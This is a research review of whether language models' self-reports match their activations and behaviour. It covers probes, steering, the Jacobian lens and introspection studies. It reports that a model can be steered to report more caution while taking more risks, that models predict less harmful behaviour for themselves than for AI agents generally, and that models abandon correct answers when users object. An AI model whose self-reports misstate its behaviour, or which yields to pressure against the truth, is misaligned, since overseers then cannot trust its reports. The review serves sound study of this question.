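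Neither this result nor the one-word test directly explains the difference between S1 and S4, because Mason reached all the models through chat services and S1 to S4 all ask for JSON. In the one-word test, the models became more like one another, but the variety within each model hardly changed. The share of distinct answers among a model's repeats was 0.42 in plain text and 0.39 in JSON. If Mason's variance figure covers all the answers to a statement, its decrease could also come from closer agreement between models, and it would then be weak evidence of how stable each model is.

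A placebo prompt could distinguish between the two readings. It would keep the length and strictness of S4 but replace the losses with an unrelated list, such as three keywords from the statement, each with an importance from 0 to 1. If the variance of I fell as much as under S4, the extra requirements would be the cause. If it fell only when the prompt asked for losses, that would support Mason's reading. The evaluator should calculate the variance separately for each model and check that the averages for different statements still differ, because a model that gave every statement an I of 0.9 would also have no variance.

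## Comparing reports with activations and behaviour

The tests so far compare a model's outputs with one another. Correlations between them cannot establish the prior state that Mason claims, because two different processes can produce the same answers. A model may assess the statement while reading it and later copy that assessment into the form, or it may look back at the text and assess it only when filling in a field. In both cases the scores, severities and themes would fit the statement and each other.

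Researchers can tell these processes apart using activations recorded between the statement and the question. This works because, in the usual language model design, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so the question cannot change what the model computed while processing the statement.

### Probes, steering and the Jacobian lens

At every token, each layer of the network reads a long list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its results to it. Researchers treat this list as a vector $h$, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors.

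A *probe* measures how far $h$ points in a chosen direction $v$. To find a direction for happiness, an experimenter can have the model answer the same questions once in a happy tone and once in a sad one, average the activations for each, and subtract. The probe score is then

$$s = h \cdot v, \qquad v \propto \bar{h}^{\text{happy}} - \bar{h}^{\text{sad}}$$

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. The direction the probe finds may also pick up something that merely accompanies the concept, such as cheerful wording.

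*Steering* tests whether the model uses the direction. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction $v$ to the residual stream, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and observes whether the output changes. A large change to the activations in almost any direction can disturb the output, so the test needs random vectors of the same length as a control. Even a clear effect shows only that the output can depend on this direction. In ordinary use, the activations may vary so little along it that other factors determine the answer.

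The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic's interpretability team released, translates activations into words. It estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would alter the final layer, averages this over many ordinary texts, and applies the model's own conversion from final activations to tokens:

$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = U J_\ell h, \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

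Here $U$ is the matrix that turns the final activations into logits. The result is a probability for every token, which indicates what the activations at that layer make the model likely to write. The lens needs no training examples for the concept under study, but it misses anything the model represents and is unlikely to put into words.

### Ratings before and after the question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) recorded a model's state before and after a question. They studied eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a user asking about topics such as vegetarian cooking or a rejected application. After every response, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was. They asked each question in a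 separate copy of the conversation, so no rating could influence another.

The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. This avoids the problem that repeated answers often don't vary at all. A model that would nearly always write 7 may still give 8 a slightly higher probability in one conversation than in another. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities could score I the same way.

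The researchers built a probe for each of the four concepts and checked them without using the ratings. When they steered a model along a probe's direction, a separate model judging pairs of responses picked the one with more of the intended quality in 63 to 97 percent of cases. Telling the models to respond in the happiest or saddest way possible, for example, moved the probe scores in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly for 31.

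They then read the probes at four places. *Prior* is the average over the model's response before the rating question, and *Start* is the token where that response begins. *Post* is the token where the answer to the question begins. *Next* is the matching token in the original conversation, after the user's real next message. The table gives the change in the rating, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of probe score, averaged over the eight models.

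| Concept | Prior | Start | Post | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Before the question, 13 of the 32 combinations had a significant positive link, and the probe explained 2.0 percent of the variance in the ratings for those 13. After the question, 19 combinations had a significant positive link, and the probe explained 13.6 percent. Both percentages are inflated because they include only the significant cases. Over all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0 percent before the question and 8.4 percent after it.

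Between the first and the tenth turn of the conversations, the average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the probe scores for the same concepts fell.

### A question that changes the state

Asking people to report an emotion can alter their physical response to it. The rating question also shifted the model's probe score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with Next. Asking how long the previous response was moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations too, and on average in the same direction, so the content of the question had little to do with the shift. The model had been writing prose, and all the questions required a single digit, so the shift is probably mostly an effect of the format.

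The shift alone cannot explain why the ratings track the earlier state so poorly, because lowering every happiness score by the same amount would not change the correlation between the earlier scores and the ratings. The question did more damage by changing how the conversations ranked. The conversations with the highest happiness scores earlier were mostly not the ones with the highest scores when the model began to answer the question. Probe scores at the starts of two consecutive responses had a median correlation of 0.50, but this fell to 0.12 when a rating question replaced the user's next message.

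Unlike a person's earlier state, a language model's activations for its previous response remain unchanged and available while it answers. Martorell and Bianchi used steering to test whether the model draws on them.

Steering along the probe of the rated concept throughout the conversation, including the question, moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the wrong direction in two. The average change was between 0.9 and 2.1 points, depending on the concept. The researchers ran the random-direction control on only the two smallest Llama models. In four of the eight cases tested there, the probe moved the rating more than any of the 20 random directions did. In the smaller model, a random direction could move a rating by almost 4 points on the ten-point scale. The 25 successes are good evidence that the probe directions can influence ratings, but some of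 them may be due only to the strength of the steering rather than its direction.

In the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, steering only the previous response barely changed the ratings, although it moved the probe score there by 9 to 16 of its usual standard deviations. Steering from the question onwards had 68 to 104 percent of the effect of steering throughout. Focus was a partial exception, because steering the whole conversation before the question produced 29 percent of the full effect.

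This is close to the experiment needed to test Mason's claim, and the model mostly failed to report the earlier state. But it covered only one small model, and happiness differs from the truth of a statement. Martorell and Bianchi point to a contrary result on confidence by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that models form a representation of their confidence while writing an answer and keep it until asked for it. Indeterminacy resembles confidence more than happiness, so declared losses might pass a test that the affective ratings failed.

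### Ratings that agree more than the probes

The ratings of different concepts at the same turn had an average correlation of 0.23. The probe scores for those concepts correlated at −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it, which is not significantly different from zero. An evaluator who saw only the ratings would infer that happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity rise and fall together in these models, but the probes show no such pattern.

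The most likely explanation for the correlation between ratings is a general tendency to answer high or low at a given point in a conversation, similar to the halo effect in essay scoring. This tendency weakened in larger models, with the correlation falling by 0.18 for each doubling of size in the Llama family and by 0.07 in Gemma. Copying between fields cannot be the cause, because each rating came from a separate copy of the conversation. Noise in the probes would pull their correlations towards zero, which might hide a positive link but would not by itself produce the negative average before the question.

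A rating should also depend more on the state it names than on other states. A rating was linked most strongly to the probe of its own concept in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would succeed in 8 on average. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the happiness rating had a link of 0.77 with the probe for interest and only 0.10 with its own. In a finer test, ratings were linked more strongly to their own probes than they would be if the probes' labels were shuffled (p = 0.013), so a little specificity remains. Unlike the correlation between ratings, this specificity did not improve with model size.

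The ratings weren't specific to the model either. They were related almost as closely to its ratings of how the user seemed as to its ratings of how "the assistant" seemed.

Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that a probe trained on happy and sad responses may measure the tone of the text more than any state behind it. They reply that a self-report is a poor measure if it doesn't track even the tone of the model's previous response, which seems right. Their other caveat affects the main comparison. The activations at Post come from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe there may partly be detecting the rating itself. If so, even the 13.6 percent overstates how well the rating reflects a state. They also used only one wording per concept, tested compressed versions of the models, and had the models answer without writing out any reasoning first.

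For a form like S4, the result means that an evaluator who reads the activations at the start of the model's answer has not yet found a prior state. An evaluator who reads them before the question would still need to compare that reading with other probes, such as one for the statement's familiarity, to establish that I follows indeterminacy in particular.

### Grammar in the lens

Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for truth, indeterminacy and falsity inside Qwen3.5-4B. They listed words of support (such as "true" and "correct"), refutation (such as "false" and "myth") and hedging (such as "maybe" and "unclear"). At each layer, they added up the probabilities that the lens gave to the words in each list and took the base-10 logarithm of the sum, which they call the log mass. A difference of 1 in log mass means a tenfold difference in probability.

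Their first experiment had three conditions with 20 prompts each. In one, an authoritative source asserted a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt broke off at the point where the model should give its verdict. Another had the user state a false belief and ask for an answer based on it. The control prompts simply stated facts. Three striking patterns appeared:

- Under conflicting evidence, refutation words had 3.3 to 4.7 orders of magnitude more probability than in the control.
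- Under false beliefs, hedging words outweighed refutation words in all 20 prompts.
- The refutation under conflict faded towards the output by a median of 2.4 orders, as if the model had reached a verdict and then suppressed it.

The three conditions also differed in grammar. A sentence that breaks off after "the claim that X is" calls for a word like "true" or "false", while one about a country's currency calls for a noun. So the researchers repeated the tests with matched templates. When the weaker source agreed, so that there was no conflict, refutation words still rose by 2.4 to 3.5 orders of magnitude over the control. True beliefs produced as much hedging as false ones. When the researchers let the model continue the conflict prompts, it stated its verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so it wasn't suppressing it. All three patterns were largely artifacts of the prompts' grammar.

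One measure survived, the balance of refutation over support:

$$B = \log_{10} F - \log_{10} T$$

Here $F$ and $T$ are the total probabilities of the refutation and support words. To see why the difference helps, suppose the template multiplies the probability of every judgement word by $g$, while the evidence gives refutation a strength $f$ and support a strength $t$. Then $F = gf$ and $T = gt$, so

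$$B = (\log_{10} g + \log_{10} f) - (\log_{10} g + \log_{10} t) = \log_{10} f - \log_{10} t$$

The template's contribution cancels out. If $f$ is 30 times $t$, $B$ is about 1.5 whether the template multiplies judgement words by 10 or by 10,000.

The cancellation is complete only if the template favours both lists equally. If it multiplies refutation by $g_F$ and support by $g_T$, then $\log_{10}(g_F/g_T)$ remains in $B$. Comparing two conditions that use the same template removes this term, since it is the same in both. A sound comparison therefore needs both the difference of logarithms and a matched template.

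With matched templates, $B$ was positive when the weaker source disagreed and negative when it agreed. $B$ differed between the two conditions by about three orders of magnitude in most of the layers tested. The sign of $B$ alone correctly identified 18 of 20 prompts with conflicting evidence and 17 of 20 with agreeing evidence.

It is less clear what the model had assessed. The disputed claims were all true and an authoritative source supported them, so a careful reader would side with that source, but the model tended to follow whichever source came last, in both its activations and its output. Language models favour words related to what they have just read, so a denial near the end of a prompt may make "false" more likely without any weighing of evidence. The smaller effect for beliefs is harder to explain in this way, because those prompts contained neither a source nor a verdict. False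 beliefs still moved $B$ towards refutation by 0.6 to 1.0 orders compared with true ones, at every layer. The activations apparently carried some information about whether the belief was true, although the amount of hedging did not reflect this.

Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues credit the result to the independence of T, I and F in neutrosophic logic. The balance can be calculated without that logic, since it is the logarithm of the odds between two word lists. They leave a comparison with ordinary measures of this kind to future work. They ran no steering experiment, so their results are correlational, and they tested only one model, which has 4 billion parameters.

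The readings don't establish a prior state in Mason's sense either. The researchers took them one token before the end of the prompt, after the model had read the words that call for a verdict. To test for an assessment made before the request, an evaluator would have to apply the lens to the statement followed by neutral text in place of the request.

### Separate directions for self-report and behaviour

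If one internal state drives two outputs, changing that state should change both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* to models' self-reported willingness to take risks and their behaviour in games of risk.

An earlier study by the same group compared shared with separate conversations, which leaves some doubt about whether a questionnaire and a game put the model in comparable states. Steering let the researchers add the same direction at the same strength during both the questionnaires and the games. They tested four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two games, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon, and on two questionnaires. One questionnaire covers general personality and the other has direct questions about risky activities.

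The nine methods used to build directions fall into the four groups in the table. The figures are median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects that random directions produced. An effect had to exceed 3.5 standard deviations to count.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
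| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from the two kinds of personal description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests but in none of the 40 behavioural tests. Steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker did not reliably make it take more risks. Directions from the model's own choices passed in all 16 behavioural tests, but their typical effect on self-report stayed within the range produced by random directions.

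Only the instructions seemed to affect both. But the instructions contain phrases such as "flip as many cards as possible", so the direction derived from them may include a preference for large numbers. After the researchers removed 12 such surface features from the directions, the one derived from the instructions kept only 32 percent of its effect on behaviour, compared with 74 percent for the one derived from the model's own choices.

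The directions for behaviour and self-report were nearly at right angles, but so are almost any two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. Directions affecting the same kind of output were much more alike than directions affecting different kinds, which is better evidence that the two are distinct. The behaviour directions also kept 92 to 97 percent of their effect on behaviour after everything they shared with the self-report directions was removed.

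Kocielnik and colleagues could therefore combine a behaviour direction $\hat{B}$ with a self-report direction $\hat{S}$ at will:

$$v \propto (1-\beta)\hat{B} \pm \beta\hat{S}$$

With a plus sign, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91 percent of cases. Changing the sign to minus raised the share of cases in which they moved in opposite directions from 8.5 to 77.4 percent. A model can therefore report more caution while taking more risks. Even with the plus sign, the agreement came from two separate pushes, so agreement between outputs is weak evidence that they share a source.

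It is unclear how far this separation extends. The directions derived from the model's choices kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other game. These directions seem to encode how many cards to turn over more than a general attitude to risk, so the study partly compares a broad self-description with a narrow habit. The separation is also incomplete. When the researchers removed directions from the model's activations at every layer, rather than only from the added vector, more of each effect disappeared, which suggests that the effects share some later processing. The study covers one trait, mid-sized models and single decisions.

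The same method would suit indeterminacy and severity. An experimenter could build a direction from statements that are hard or easy to settle, add it while the model reads a new statement, and ask for I and the worst severity in separate conversations. If this raised both values and a random direction did not, a shared assessment would become a much better explanation. The experimenter would also have to remove a preference for large numbers, since that alone would raise both fields.

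### Self-reports and rated behaviour

Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, but anyone with access to a model can compare its reports with its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) did this with a questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality tests, so a mismatch might only have meant that human traits don't fit language models.

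Contreras gave 300 items to 25 models 30 times, each in a fresh conversation. The answers formed five stable scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Their internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, the standardised form of alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

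The formula correlates the items only with each other, so a high alpha is not evidence that the items match anything outside the questionnaire. Alpha also rises with the number of items. The responsiveness scale has 29 items, so an average correlation of just 0.3 would give an alpha of 0.93.

To check the scales, Contreras collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between a model's self-report and the human ratings of its behaviour was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of three language models acting as judges, so poor ratings are not the main reason for the low correlation. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings of the five scales, but they correlated at −0.14 with self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick, which Mason also used,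 described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded.

Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for the number of scales), but it is still a reason not to validate one model's self-report only against another model's ratings.

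Some of the mismatch may come from the item format. Asking about a habit directly and offering a choice of actions in a scenario produced unrelated rankings of the models, even for the same habit. Behaviour was also measured on only 20 requests. But the central result applies to any structured output. A model's answers can be stable and highly consistent with each other while barely predicting what it does.

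Nobody has checked Mason's fields this way. An evaluator could offer the model a game in which a correct verdict on a statement earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and passing scores zero. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above three quarters, so a model that reports a high I should usually pass. The game would need statements that someone can eventually settle, such as forecasts, because nobody could score a verdict on the paradox.

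### Self-descriptions that fit any model

A model's self-report can predict its behaviour without containing any information specific to that model. If all assistants tend to give way to pressure on the same topics, a description of assistants in general could predict how each one behaves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested for this with nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model configurations from six developers.

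One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user objected. The model was then asked to predict its rate for every subject, and the correlation between the predicted and measured rates was calculated. In other conversations, the model was asked about capable AI agents in general. The table gives the average correlations over all the evaluations.

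| Whose answers, and about whom | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Removing the model from the question did not lower the correlation. The last row has an unfair advantage, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their noise. In a fairer comparison that used each model's answers separately, they correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

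There was something specific to know, at least in some evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is particular to a model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 0.04 for which subjects a model finds hard, where models largely agree, and about 0.97 for keeping to company policies while acting as an agent. Low self-knowledge is unsurprising in the former case but informative in the latter.

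Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general consistently lowered the rates of harmful behaviour they predicted, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had only a description and by 0.09 when they saw the items. Frontier models weren't detectably better at describing themselves, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour.

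*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), a quick experiment from this month, is consistent with the findings above. Recent Claude and OpenAI models recognised their family but not their version or size when these weren't in the system prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. Models barely revised their estimates even after testing themselves with code and web access.

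Generic answers are not necessarily a fault when models assess statements. Two competent readers should both find the parity of the stars impossible to determine. But Mason claims that the fields report the model's own assessment, and a generic answer would look the same. An evaluator could ask Claude, in separate conversations, for its own I score and for the I score a typical AI model would give. The interesting cases are those where models differ, as DeepSeek and Claude did on the paradox. If DeepSeek's I score predicted DeepSeek's later behaviour or activations better than Claude's I score did, DeepSeek's scores would contain information specific to DeepSeek.

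### Evidence on introspection

Introspection research tests directly whether models can report their internal states. The best-known positive evidence is Lindsey's (2026) *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey added the representation of a known concept to a model's activations, then asked the model about its state. The models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

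Because the experimenter plants the state, the report can be checked against a right answer. Mason's five statements mostly have no such answer. But noticing a planted concept is a different task from putting a number on a state that arose while the model was reading, and a model that can do one may not be able to do the other.

Critics also want proof that a model's report draws on its internal state and isn't inferred from the text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose counting a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the internal state than an outsider could get with the same or less computation. Models asked about their own temperature setting appeared to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one.

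Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of positive result. In one, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well, so the task didn't require access to the activations. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal states, but could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. They seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying where the change had occurred.

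The text-only classifier would be a useful control for S4 as well. A probe on activations recorded at the end of a statement may predict the model's later I only because the activations encode the topic, and topics differ in how uncertain they are. If a classifier given only the statement's words predicts I equally well, the probe's success is no evidence that the model had made an assessment. Using pairs of statements with the same topic but different certainty would make it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting the topic alone.

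*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Much of what looks like self-access can be explained without introspection, which generally weakens the case for it but doesn't settle the matter. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models whose activations only their developers can examine, and Shiller concludes that researchers with that access must now show that their models are different. Mason's claim is easier to test in this respect because three of the five models have public weights.
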